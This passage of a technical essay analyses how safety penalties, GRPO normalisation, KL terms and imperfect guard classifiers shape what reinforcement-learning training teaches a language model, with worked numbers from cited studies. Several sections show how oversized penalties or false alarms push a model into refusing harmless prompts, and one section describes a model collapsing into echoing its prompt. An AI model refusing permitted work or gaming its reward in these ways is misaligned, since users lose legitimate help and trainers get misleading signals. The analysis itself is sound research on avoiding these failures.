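where C is the quality of the clinical work from 0 to 1, F₁ and F₂ are deductions for safety failures, and E covers technical errors and interviews that run too long. The result can't go above 3 or below −6.

F₁ comes from four "critical" flags. The penalty is 3.0 for recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient, and 2.0 each for inventing facts, giving a treatment plan before finishing the assessment, and settling on a diagnosis too early. F₂ comes from four flags aimed at hard cases. The penalty is 2.0 each for missing a warning sign and going along with an inappropriate request, and 1.5 each for leaving out a critical question and judging the case less urgent than it is.

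Only the worst flag in each group counts, because the team wanted to avoid penalising twice for failures that tend to occur together. An otherwise perfect interview that ends with a dangerous prescription gets a reward of 3 − 3 = 0. If the model also invents part of the patient's history, the reward stays at 0 because both failures are in the same group. Missing a warning sign belongs to the other group and lowers the reward to −2.

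Unlike the strong penalty L, these deductions don't remove the credit for good work. An otherwise perfect interview that underrates the urgency of the case earns 1.5, the same as an interview with no safety errors but half the clinical quality. The formula makes this trade-off explicit, but whether it is sensible is a medical question.

In the key-fob example, with a flag of 3.0 for the unsafe answer and 1.5 for the borderline one, the formula ranks the partial answer first. The borderline answer would rank first only if its flag were below 0.9. The bare refusal scores 0.3 in this example, but in a psychiatric interview it would also omit critical questions and score −1.2, below the unsafe answer. Penalties for omission can therefore stop a model from staying safe by saying nothing, but they need to be weighed against penalties for harm.

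The team tested the trained model on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour:

| Failure | Deduction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous treatment | 3.0 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed warning sign | 2.0 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Urgency underrated | 1.5 | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The failure with the largest deduction fell by the largest proportion, but missed warning signs, which carried a larger deduction than underrated urgency, fell by less. The comparison is between the model before and after training with one set of deductions, so it can't show how their sizes affected the results. The grader was also imperfect. Schmidgall and colleagues found a correlation of just under 0.6 between its clinical scores and psychiatrists' ratings of the same transcripts.

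### The classifier's probability as the reward

Some designs skip the penalty and reward the model with the guard model's own estimate that an output is safe. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used

r = p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

where the two probabilities are those the guard assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its verdict. They combined this with a reward for laying out the reasoning in the right format. The formula belongs to a comparison model that they trained with GRPO. Their own method, ThinkSafe, has the model write its own training examples, keeps those that a guard accepts, and fine-tunes on them without this reward.

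With this reward, s should be read as the guard's estimate of the probability that an answer is safe, which is 60 percent for the borderline answer. That answer earns 0.6 of the maximum whether the possible harm is trivial or grave. The partial answer and the refusal both earn 1 because the formula doesn't include helpfulness.

The KL term offers some protection against refusing everything. Lee and colleagues set β at 0.04, so the switch from 1 to 99 percent refusal in the earlier example would reduce the reward by about 0.18. If the model's answers to a harmful prompt average 0.3, refusing gains 0.7, which is more than the penalty. Refusing a harmless prompt whose answers already average 0.98 gains only 0.02, so the penalty outweighs it.

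GRPO weakens that protection because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so a tiny difference in the guard's confidence may change the model as much as a real violation would.

In the experiment, the reward reduced a combined failure rate from 48.2 to 37.0 percent on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the average score on maths and science tests rose from 45.0 to 45.7. ThinkSafe had a lower failure rate, 29.7 percent, and a lower test score, 44.0, and took about a seventh of the time. The failure rate averages three tests of harmful answers and one of needless refusals, so it could fall even if needless refusals increased.

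### The product of helpfulness and safety

Multiplying the two scores brings helpfulness back in without a threshold:

R = h × s

OpenAI used this form in the safe-completions training of GPT-5. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets almost none. The unsafe answer gets 0, the borderline answer 0.54, the partial answer 0.6 and the refusal 0.1. The partial answer ranks first only narrowly. If the grader gave the borderline answer a safety score of 0.7 instead of 0.6, that answer would get 0.63 and rank first.

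The product's main weakness lies at the bottom of the scale. Build instructions earn 0 and a bare refusal earns 0.1, so the worst thing the model can do is only slightly worse than being unhelpful. This matters when the model is unsure how its answer will turn out. Suppose a full answer is either entirely safe and worth 1 or unsafe and worth 0. The product is then the same as setting L to 0 in the break-even formula, and answering beats refusing until the risk reaches

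(1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0) = 90%

| Alternative to a full answer | Highest risk worth taking under the product | With a strong penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal, worth 0.1 | 90% | 9% |
| Partial answer, worth 0.6 | 40% | 4% |

The option of a partial answer makes the product a much safer reward, but a model trained to maximise it would still choose a full answer with a 39 percent chance of being unsafe. An additive penalty has no such limit, because the developer can make L as large as they want.

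Multiplying the product by 10 doesn't help, since that is equivalent to cutting β to a tenth. Squaring s lowers the borderline answer's reward to 0.32 and leaves the unsafe answer's at 0. It is more useful to keep the product and subtract L only when the safety score is very low, say below 0.2. With L at 4, the rewards become −4, 0.54, 0.6 and 0.1.

### Taking the logarithm

Another way to widen the gap at the bottom is to use a curve that is steep for bad outputs and nearly flat for good ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one for reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A single score means little until there is something to compare it with, so they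 choose a reference response for each prompt and use

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the output's score, r_ref is the reference's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The new reward u is therefore the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the output to the reference.

When r is five points below the reference, a small increase in r raises u by 99 percent as much. At the reference, the same increase raises u by 50 percent as much, and five points above it, by less than 1 percent. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about 10, compared with the starting model. Training on u multiplies it by only 1.01. Few people would notice much difference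 between two answers that good, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and safety gives

log p(helpful enough) + log p(safe enough) = log [p(helpful enough) × p(safe enough)]

This is the logarithm of a product, and the product equals the probability of being good on both properties if the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and output. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both properties with one that beats it 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. The raw scores have the same sum, but the product is about 1.8 times as large for the balanced answer.

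If h and s in the key-fob example stand for these probabilities, the four responses keep the order they had under the product, but the unsafe one falls much further. With a safety score of 0.01 it earns −4.6, while the refusal earns −2.3. At 0.001 it earns −6.9, and its reward has no lower limit as the score approaches zero. When a partial answer is available, the highest risk of an unsafe answer worth taking drops from 40 percent under the plain product to about 11 percent if unsafe answers score 0.01, or 7 percent if they score 0.001.

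A developer who wants more caution can also give the safety term extra weight. Tripling it puts the unsafe answer at −13.8 and the borderline one at −1.64, which is still above the refusal. With the straight deduction, by contrast, any L above 2 pushed the borderline answer below the refusal.

The reference determines where the curve flattens. For safety, the team used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". An answer judged as safe as the refusal earns log 0.5, or −0.69, so a safer answer can gain at most 0.69 more. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the level that the best 15 percent exceeded. A bare refusal would normally fall well below that level, where the curve is steep.

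In tests on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, a separate model judged models trained on the transformed rewards to be better on helpfulness and safety together than models trained on the sum of raw scores, at every strength of the KL term. Models trained on the raw sum usually fell short on either helpfulness or safety, and got worse as they moved far from the starting model. The experiment supports using the curve to combine the two scores, but it didn't measure how often the models produced gravely harmful answers.

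For those answers, the size of the penalty depends on the reward model's confidence. The penalty is larger by 2.3 at a safety probability of 0.001 than at 0.01, even though the model is nearly certain in both cases that the answer is unsafe. Neither probability measures how much harm the answer could do.

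## What does training do with a very large penalty?

Once a penalty has made unsafe outputs rare, increasing it can prevent only a few more. The other effects of a larger penalty depend on how well the model can avoid unsafe outputs without refusing, and on how the training algorithm rescales rewards.

### The best policy under a KL term

With a KL term, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. This means that r − β ln(π/π₀) has the same value for every output, and solving for π gives

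π = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales.

Suppose that on some prompt the starting model refuses 40 percent of the time, gives a borderline answer 40 percent of the time, and splits the rest evenly between unsafe answers and clean ones (safe and not borderline). With β = 1, h = 1 and f = 0, the best policies are:

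| Penalties | Unsafe | Borderline | Clean | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| L = 1, w = 0 | 2.05% | 60.54% | 15.14% | 22.27% |
| L = 5, w = 0 | 0.04% | 61.79% | 15.45% | 22.73% |
| L = 10, w = 0 | 0.0003% | 61.81% | 15.45% | 22.74% |
| L = 5, w = 1.5 | 0.07% | 26.51% | 29.70% | 43.71% |

Raising L from 5 to 10 moves every share by less than 0.1 point. Even an infinite L would leave refusals at 22.7 percent, because it could only divide the remaining unsafe share among the other outputs. Raising w to 1.5 nearly doubles both refusals and clean answers, which rise together because neither penalty affects the ratio between them. The unsafe share also rises slightly, because the share that borderline answers lose is spread across all the other outputs. Once L is above about 5, changing w therefore affects this model's outputs far more than changing L.

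With a weaker KL term, much smaller penalties are enough. At β = 0.1, the unsafe share falls below 0.001 percent even with L at 0, because unsafe answers earn no helpfulness reward. Raising w from 0 to 1.5 then increases the clean share from 20 percent to more than 99.9 percent, replacing the borderline answers that made up the other 80 percent. There are almost no refusals at either setting. The jump in refusals in the table therefore depends on a KL term strong enough to keep the model near a starting point where clean answers are rare.

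Some developers drop the term altogether. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop it for maths, arguing that a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, unlike a learned reward model. Without the term, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs, so the size of L doesn't matter as long as unsafe outputs aren't among them. Safety classifiers are learned models, so this argument for dropping the term doesn't apply to them.

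The formula also assumes that training can lower the probability of each unsafe output separately. Suppose instead, as the break-even calculation does, that the model can choose only whether to answer, and that one in six of its answers remains unsafe, as at the start. With β at 1 and w at 0, answering earns (5 − L)/6 on average. At L = 5 that equals the reward for refusing, so refusals stay at 40 percent. They rise to 60 percent at L = 10 and 89 percent at L = 20. Real models are probably somewhere in between. They can leave out a step that they recognise as dangerous, but they can't always foresee which answers the classifier will reject. The less they can foresee this, the more a very large L increases refusals.

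No finite penalty brings the unsafe share to exactly zero. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for an emotional-support system in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*. A small network, not a language model, picks one of ten counselling strategies, including crisis intervention. If it picks each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of that strategy's estimated value, the probability of the safe choice approaches 1 only as the penalty for missing a crisis goes to infinity.

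The actual rewards were modest: +4 for intervening in a crisis, −1 for missing one and −2 for a false alarm. Despite its smaller penalty, a missed crisis loses more reward than a false alarm (5 against 2), because it also forfeits the +4. On these safety rewards alone, intervening has the higher expected reward once the chance of a crisis exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent.

In tests, the network intervened in 80.7 percent of 938 high-risk cases and 3.05 percent of normal ones. In 9.2 percent of the high-risk cases, it assigned some other strategy a value at least as high as that of intervening, although the immediate reward always favoured intervention and the network's input included the correct risk level. These are failures of learning that a larger penalty would not obviously fix. Without the safety reward, the final language model missed 64 percent of high-risk cases, compared with 31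 percent with it. The reward clearly mattered, but this comparison can't show whether a penalty of 10 would have worked better than a penalty of 1.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The training signal that GRPO computes for each output is called its *advantage*. In He and colleagues' example, where seven outputs earn 1 and the eighth earns −L, the size of the penalty cancels because the gap between the two rewards, d = 1 + L, appears both above and below the division. The unsafe output is 7d/8 below the group mean and the standard deviation is √7 · d/8, which gives −√7, or about −2.65. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation and gets −2.47, but L cancels there as well.)

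When the safe outputs differ among themselves, a larger L does have an effect, though not the intended one. Take a group with three clean answers worth 1, four borderline answers worth 0.6 (so w = 0.4) and one unsafe answer:

| L | Clean | Borderline | Unsafe | Gap between clean and borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.19 | −2.59 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.33 | −2.64 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.37 | −2.65 | 0.01 |

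As L grows, the signal against the unsafe answer barely changes, but the gap between clean and borderline answers shrinks from 0.43 to almost nothing. The weak penalty therefore has less and less effect on training in this group. The borderline answers have positive advantages, so training reinforces them, more strongly at L = 10 than at L = 2.

If the eighth answer is clean instead of unsafe, the group has four answers at 1 and four at 0.6, and the advantages become +1 and −1. Training now discourages the same borderline answers. The size of w cancels out here too, since a penalty of 0.004 would give the same two advantages.

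Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also undermines penalties that grow with severity. A nerve-agent recipe with a penalty of 100 and a tasteless joke with a penalty of 1 get the same advantage if each is the only bad output in its own group of eight and the other seven outputs get equal rewards.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call a related effect *difficulty bias*. With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies the differences by about 3 in a group split seven to one, but only by 2 in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that this gives more weight to prompts where nearly all outputs earn the same reward than to prompts where the rewards are evenly split. This may sometimes be useful for safety, because a rare violation gets a strong correction, but a rare and trivial fault gets an equally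 strong one.

They also identify a bias in GRPO towards longer bad answers. GRPO averages the signal over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an output, so each token of a bad 1,000-token answer, including an unsafe one, receives a tenth of the correction it would in a 100-token answer.

### Groups that are all safe or all unsafe

If every output in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a group of eight unsafe answers, even if each has a penalty of a million. It may still learn something about helpfulness from eight safe answers, but nothing about the penalty. If 1 percent of the answers to a prompt are unsafe, only 7.7 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one. At 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 in 100 will. Raising the penalty L doesn't help with this, but sampling more outputs per prompt does. With groups of 64, the 7.7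 percent becomes 47 percent.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *CHASE*, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to resist attempts to trick it. Complying with a harmful prompt earned 0, and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1 depending on the quality of the refusal. About 800 of the training prompts were plainly harmful ones that the model already refused, and about 800 more were disguised versions that it had fallen for. When sampled, the model refused nearly every time on the first set and complied nearly every time on the second, so few groups of outputs contained both.

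The team describes the resulting signal as close to zero. That seems too strong for the first set, where refusals of differing quality would still produce advantages, although those groups could teach the model only how to refuse, not when. Refusals of the disguised prompts still rose from 0 to 48 percent, so either some groups did include a refusal or what the model learned from the plain prompts carried over.

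The team then stopped relying on the reward. They sampled many outputs from the half-trained model at a setting that makes unusual outputs more likely, kept the best refusal for each disguised prompt, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce it. Where the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal. This second stage trains the model on refusals it hardly ever produces by itself, which no penalty can do.

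### Where the removed probability goes

Under the KL formula, outputs with equal rewards gain in equal proportion when unsafe ones disappear. A neural network doesn't follow this exactly, because an adjustment that makes one output less likely also changes the probabilities of related outputs.

The clearest evidence comes from a different training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Instead of a reward, DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The gap can widen while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response falls from 40 to 10 percent and the rejected one from 40 to 1 percent, the preferred response becomes ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 69 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses.

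Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and show that probability can shift to answers that mean the opposite of what the trainer wants. They trained small models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 percent to as low as 1 percent, and "Yes" became more likely. They explain that the model represents words as vectors and that training pushes it along the difference between the two answers' vectors. This subtraction removes much of what "No" and "Never" have in common, including their negative meaning, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

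They then tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. Both models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 percent of requests both responses were refusals, and a separate model chose the better one. Training reduced the refusal rate on these requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals increased when they trained only on the 5 percent of pairs whose responses differed most, according to a measure based on the model's internal representations.

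Reinforcement learning has a safeguard that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks. If probability moves to harmful answers, the policy starts to produce them, and the reward function penalises them in the next round. Probability could still build up in a kind of harm that the classifier misses. GRPO may also create conditions like those in Razin's experiment. In a group of eight refusals with slightly different quality scores, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-sized updates, which raise the probability of some refusals and lower that of others that are nearly identical. These experiments tested direct preference methods and not GRPO, so whether this causes the same kind of displacement is an open question.

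Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, report that large penalties can lead a model to produce useless text. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles, with rewards typically between 0.1 and 0.8. Penalties for copying, repetition, lack of variety and empty replies could add up to more than the reward. The model began echoing its prompt, then its standing instructions, then other familiar text. They cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent to rebalance them against the rewards.

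This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They made several changes without running a controlled comparison, and they give −0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the total after the fix. They also suggest that the model settled on eight identical posts per group because it had learned that identical outputs are safe. A simpler explanation is that one template received few penalties, and once every output followed it, the groups no longer provided any signal to change.

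The rule of thumb that penalties should total no more than half of a typical reward would be dangerous in a safety reward. If the reward for a safe answer (h) is 1 and the reward for refusing (f) is 0, the rule limits the penalty for an unsafe output (L) to 0.5. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing until the risk of an unsafe output reaches 67 percent.

### Changing how rewards are scaled

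The simplest way to avoid the cancellation is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues do this in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which also removes the averaging over an output's length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the resulting advantage is the same as that of another algorithm, RLOO, apart from a constant factor.

In the group with three clean, four borderline and one unsafe answer, the unsafe answer now has an advantage of −2.4 when L is 2 and −9.4 when L is 10. The gap between clean and borderline answers is 0.4 in both cases. The advantages therefore preserve the relative sizes of L and w, so a nerve-agent recipe again counts for more in training than a joke.

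In experiments on maths problems with rewards of 0 and 1, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers shorter without hurting accuracy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation generally led to worse final results on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. None of these experiments combined a large penalty with a small one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a serious problem when they combined rewards of different sizes. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for a correct call and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. The results are averages of five runs:

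| Training | Tool-call accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. The team attributes this to unstable training. In groups where only the format varied, division had probably been amplifying the small format reward, which otherwise counted for little beside the larger reward. Without division, a weak penalty of 0.4 would likewise count for little beside a strong penalty of 10.

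GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds up the results. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't change their relative sizes. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns music into programs, explains that if the rewards are added before they are normalised, the one that varies most can dominate.

The safety reward can be split in the same way. One part scores a clean answer 1, a borderline answer 0.6 and an unsafe answer 0. The other scores an unsafe answer −L and any other answer 0. When the parts are normalised separately, the clean answers end up 1.27 above the borderline ones for every L, compared with 0.43 or 0.11 under GRPO.

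But the size of L still cancels. To make the strong penalty count for more, a developer has to multiply its normalised score by a weight. A single weight treats all violations alike, so serious and minor ones would need separate parts, each with its own weight.

Changing a reward's weight doesn't always have the expected effect either. Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a maths model for correct answers and for staying under a length limit. The length limit was much easier to learn. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, and the model clearly wrote more over-long answers only when the weight was 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the GDPO training method, this raised accuracy on a hard competition set from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, although the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

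The safety reward with a single cutoff score already has such a condition, because only answers above the cutoff get credit for helpfulness. The condition still holds if the algorithm cancels the size of L.

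## What if the safety classifier is unsure near the threshold?

A classifier can label nearly every output correctly even though most of the penalties it triggers fall on harmless ones. Suppose 1 percent of a model's outputs are unsafe, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 85 percent of the penalties fall on harmless outputs. If training cuts the unsafe share to 0.1 percent and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the figure rises to 98 percent.

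### What false alarms do to training

The model can still learn to avoid unsafe outputs when the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose an answer earns h = 1 if it passes and loses L = 9 if it is flagged. A harmless answer then earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8. The gap is 8.5, which is 0.85 times the gap of 10 under a perfect classifier. This factor equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

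Statisticians call that difference Youden's index. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and a checker that makes random mistakes. They showed that the model improves if the index is positive, gets worse if it is negative, and drifts if it is zero. The proportion of bad outputs doesn't affect the direction. When the index is positive, lowering it mostly slows learning. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, deliberately corrupted the pass-or-fail results, and saw learning switch to unlearning where their theory predicted.

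*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes an earlier favourable result from training on noisy data mainly to correct labels left in the supposedly noisy data. With truly noisy data, two refinements of GRPO did no better than ordinary GRPO.

The result of Rad and colleagues carries over only partly to safety, because their model has no option to refuse and false alarms encourage refusal. If a refusal gets a reward of 0 and the classifier never flags one, then an answer with true risk p has an expected reward of 0.5 − 8.5p, and refusing scores higher once p exceeds 5.9 percent. Without classifier errors, refusing would score higher only once p exceeded 10 percent.

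A larger L makes this much worse. At L = 19, false alarms alone reduce the average reward for a harmless answer to zero, so with any larger penalty the model does best by refusing every question, even those with no risk. The L = 999 calculated earlier for tolerating one unsafe answer in a thousand therefore works only if the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent.

The other reason is that real classifiers don't make mistakes at random. The 5 percent of harmless answers the classifier wrongly flags may all come from a tenth of the harmless prompts, such as those about killing Python processes, where it flags half of the answers. With L at 9, answering one of these prompts earns −4 on average, so the model learns to refuse them while still answering the others. The misses may be concentrated too. If the classifier always overlooks one kind of harm, training reinforces that kind of output. *Checking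 the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces a reward r of 0 or 1 with

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

where ρ₀ is the chance that a bad output passes and ρ₁ the chance that a good one fails. With the error rates above, passing earns 1.06 and being flagged earns −0.12. Harmless outputs then average exactly 1 and unsafe ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect classifier. In tests on maths problems with artificial errors, models trained on corrected rewards came close to models trained on clean ones. But a correction based on overall rates doesn't help when the errors are concentrated, because the overall rate is then wrong for nearly every kind of prompt.

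### Two thresholds with a weak penalty between them

A developer can also reserve the strong penalty for outputs that the classifier is confident about. Suppose its scores for the 10,000 outputs are distributed like this:

| Classifier score | Harmless outputs | Unsafe outputs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 9,405 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 400 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 95 | 70 | 42% |

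With a single threshold at 0.5, all 585 outputs in the lower two rows lose the full amount. With a second threshold at 0.9, the 420 outputs in the middle lose only the weak penalty w, here 0.5:

| Design (L = 9) | Average reward, harmless | Average reward, unsafe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without errors | 1 | −9 | 10% |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 0.50 | −8.0 | 5.9% |
| One threshold at 0.9 | 0.90 | −6.0 | 13.1% |
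| Thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.88 | −6.1 | 12.7% |

Two thresholds cut the average loss on harmless answers from 0.5 to 0.12 and keep about four fifths of the gap between harmless and unsafe answers. But 20 unsafe outputs now receive 0.5 instead of −9, which makes the reward slightly too lenient. Raising L to about 11.4 would bring the break-even risk back to 10 percent.

Most of the improvement comes from moving the strong penalty up to 0.9, as the third row shows. The weak penalty gives the model a reason to make doubtful answers more clearly safe. With only the 0.9 threshold, an answer that scores 0.85 earns the same reward as an equally helpful one that scores 0.05. With w at 0.5, rewriting the first answer to score below 0.5 increases its reward as long as it keeps more than half of its helpfulness.

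The size of w can come from the same figures. If q is the share of outputs in the middle band that are really unsafe, the average loss they would suffer under a perfect classifier is

w = q × (h + L)

Here the penalty is 0.048 × 10, or about 0.48. For a more serious category of harm with L at 99, the same band would need a substantial penalty of 4.8.

People have to measure q, the share of outputs in the band that are unsafe, by checking a sample of them. They can't read q off the classifier's scores, since in this example outputs scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 are unsafe only about 5 percent of the time. They also have to measure it again during training, because different outputs land in the band as the policy changes.

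### Scores that cluster at zero and one

All this assumes that the classifier gives middling scores to the outputs it is likely to get wrong. Jiang and colleagues argue that guard models mostly don't. They say that ordinary classifiers produce "sharply peaked" probabilities, while models that reason about a written policy before deciding often produce "excessively flat" ones.

Peaked scores leave the middle band nearly empty. If the classifier in the example made the same mistakes but scored nearly every output below 0.1 or above 0.9, almost all of the 495 false alarms would get the strong penalty again, and the average for harmless answers would return to about 0.5. If scores are so flat that none exceeds 0.9, no output gets the strong penalty, however dangerous it is.

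Measurements support the first complaint. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found that several made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and they consider anything above 10 percent poor. On model responses, the best guard averaged 11.4 percent and Meta's Llama Guard 2 averaged 23.2 percent. These are older guards, but the 2026 reasoning guard described earlier has the same problem.

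Rescaling can spread the scores out. Temperature scaling, which the team found useful for responses, divides the classifier's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82. This can move outputs back into the middle band, but it never changes their order, so a harmless warning that scored higher than a real recipe will still score higher.

A classifier trained on two labels does not necessarily rank outputs by severity. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested this with prompts and responses that people had sorted into five tiers, from benign to extreme. Under strict rules only benign items counted as safe, and under loose rules the lowest three tiers did. For each set of rules, the team picked the threshold that worked best on separate data. Even so, the larger Qwen3Guard model's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under strict rules to 67.1 under loose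 ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under strict rules, the same score a classifier gets by flagging everything when half of the items are unsafe.

The paper's own guard model, FlexGuard, gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting close to scores that a language model had assigned using written rules. With thresholds chosen in the same way, FlexGuard had an F1 score of 84.0 under strict rules and 78.3 under loose ones. Some decline is expected because only a quarter of the items count as unsafe under the loose rules, and F1 tends to fall as unsafe items become rarer. The risk score would suit a penalty graded by severity, but it doesn't measure doubt. The language model that supplied the training scores also agreed with people on only 72 percent of prompts and 65 percent of responses, even after corrections.

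### A reward model that reads the rules

Jiang and colleagues designed their classifier, the Configurable Safety Reward Model, for use as a reward. It takes a written set of rules and the conversation as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

Two kinds of training data are meant to teach the classifier to give graded scores. For the first, a language model invents two rules for each conversation, one that the conversation would break and one that it would not. The team then adds these to the rules or leaves them out, so the same text is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. The second kind uses the ordered guidelines described earlier, which forbid more or fewer subcategories of a harm. The classifier sees one conversation under a strict guideline and a lenient one, and learns to rate it as more likely to be safe under the lenient one. (The formula in the paper appears to reverse the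 two.) This brings severity into the score, because a scene with a severed limb might fail under nearly every guideline and a fist fight only under the strictest.

On BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers, the model's calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.119 for Llama Guard 3. On CoSApien, which tests unfamiliar rules, it was 0.076 against 0.169. The team credits the strictness pairs for most of the lower error, but on these two sets the error fell further when they added the invented rules. The strictness pairs clearly taught the model to rank guidelines, raising its accuracy at picking the stricter of two BeaverTails guidelines from 58 to 76 percent.

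The more important test is what happens to a policy trained on these scores. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five imagined products, each with its own rules, multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score. Here are the results for three of them with an online algorithm that, unlike GRPO, normalises across the whole batch:

| Product | Llama Guard 3 as reward | General Llama model as reward | Configurable model as reward |
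|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic book publisher | 0.62 safe, 4.46 helpful | 0.92 safe, 3.80 helpful | 0.77 safe, 4.75 helpful |
| Film production | 0.78 safe, 4.28 helpful | 0.87 safe, 3.49 helpful | 0.81 safe, 4.93 helpful |
| Public prosecutor | 0.84 safe, 4.53 helpful | 0.94 safe, 4.12 helpful | 0.85 safe, 4.89 helpful |

The configurable model produced safer and more helpful policies than Llama Guard 3 in all five products. Llama Guard's published figures are identical for the other two, which suggests a copying error. The configurable model's policies were somewhat less safe but much more helpful than those from a general-purpose Llama model given the same rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on the product, and a publisher of children's books might well prefer the general-purpose model's safety score of 0.92.

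The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of graded scores. Llama Guard 3 barely responds to changes in the written rules, so the policies trained with it may have done worse because it was enforcing different rules. A fairer test would compare the configurable model's full scores with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1.

### A third label for disputed cases

The guard model can also label borderline cases itself. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the label "controversial" for these. The Qwen Team had few natural examples, so they applied the label where a strict and a loose classifier disagreed. They split their 1.19 million training examples into two halves, trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half, and had each pair label the other half to keep it from repeating labels it had memorised. A larger model then helped to clean up the results.

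The report is inconsistent about how the mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects the classifier. It first says that extra safe examples made a model more permissive, but then says that the strict classifier was trained on extra safe examples. Anyone trying to reproduce the method would have to check which is right.

The team also trained a version with 4 billion parameters without the third label, so the effect of having it is visible. These are F1 scores, with controversial items counted as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode:

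| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| XSTest responses | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

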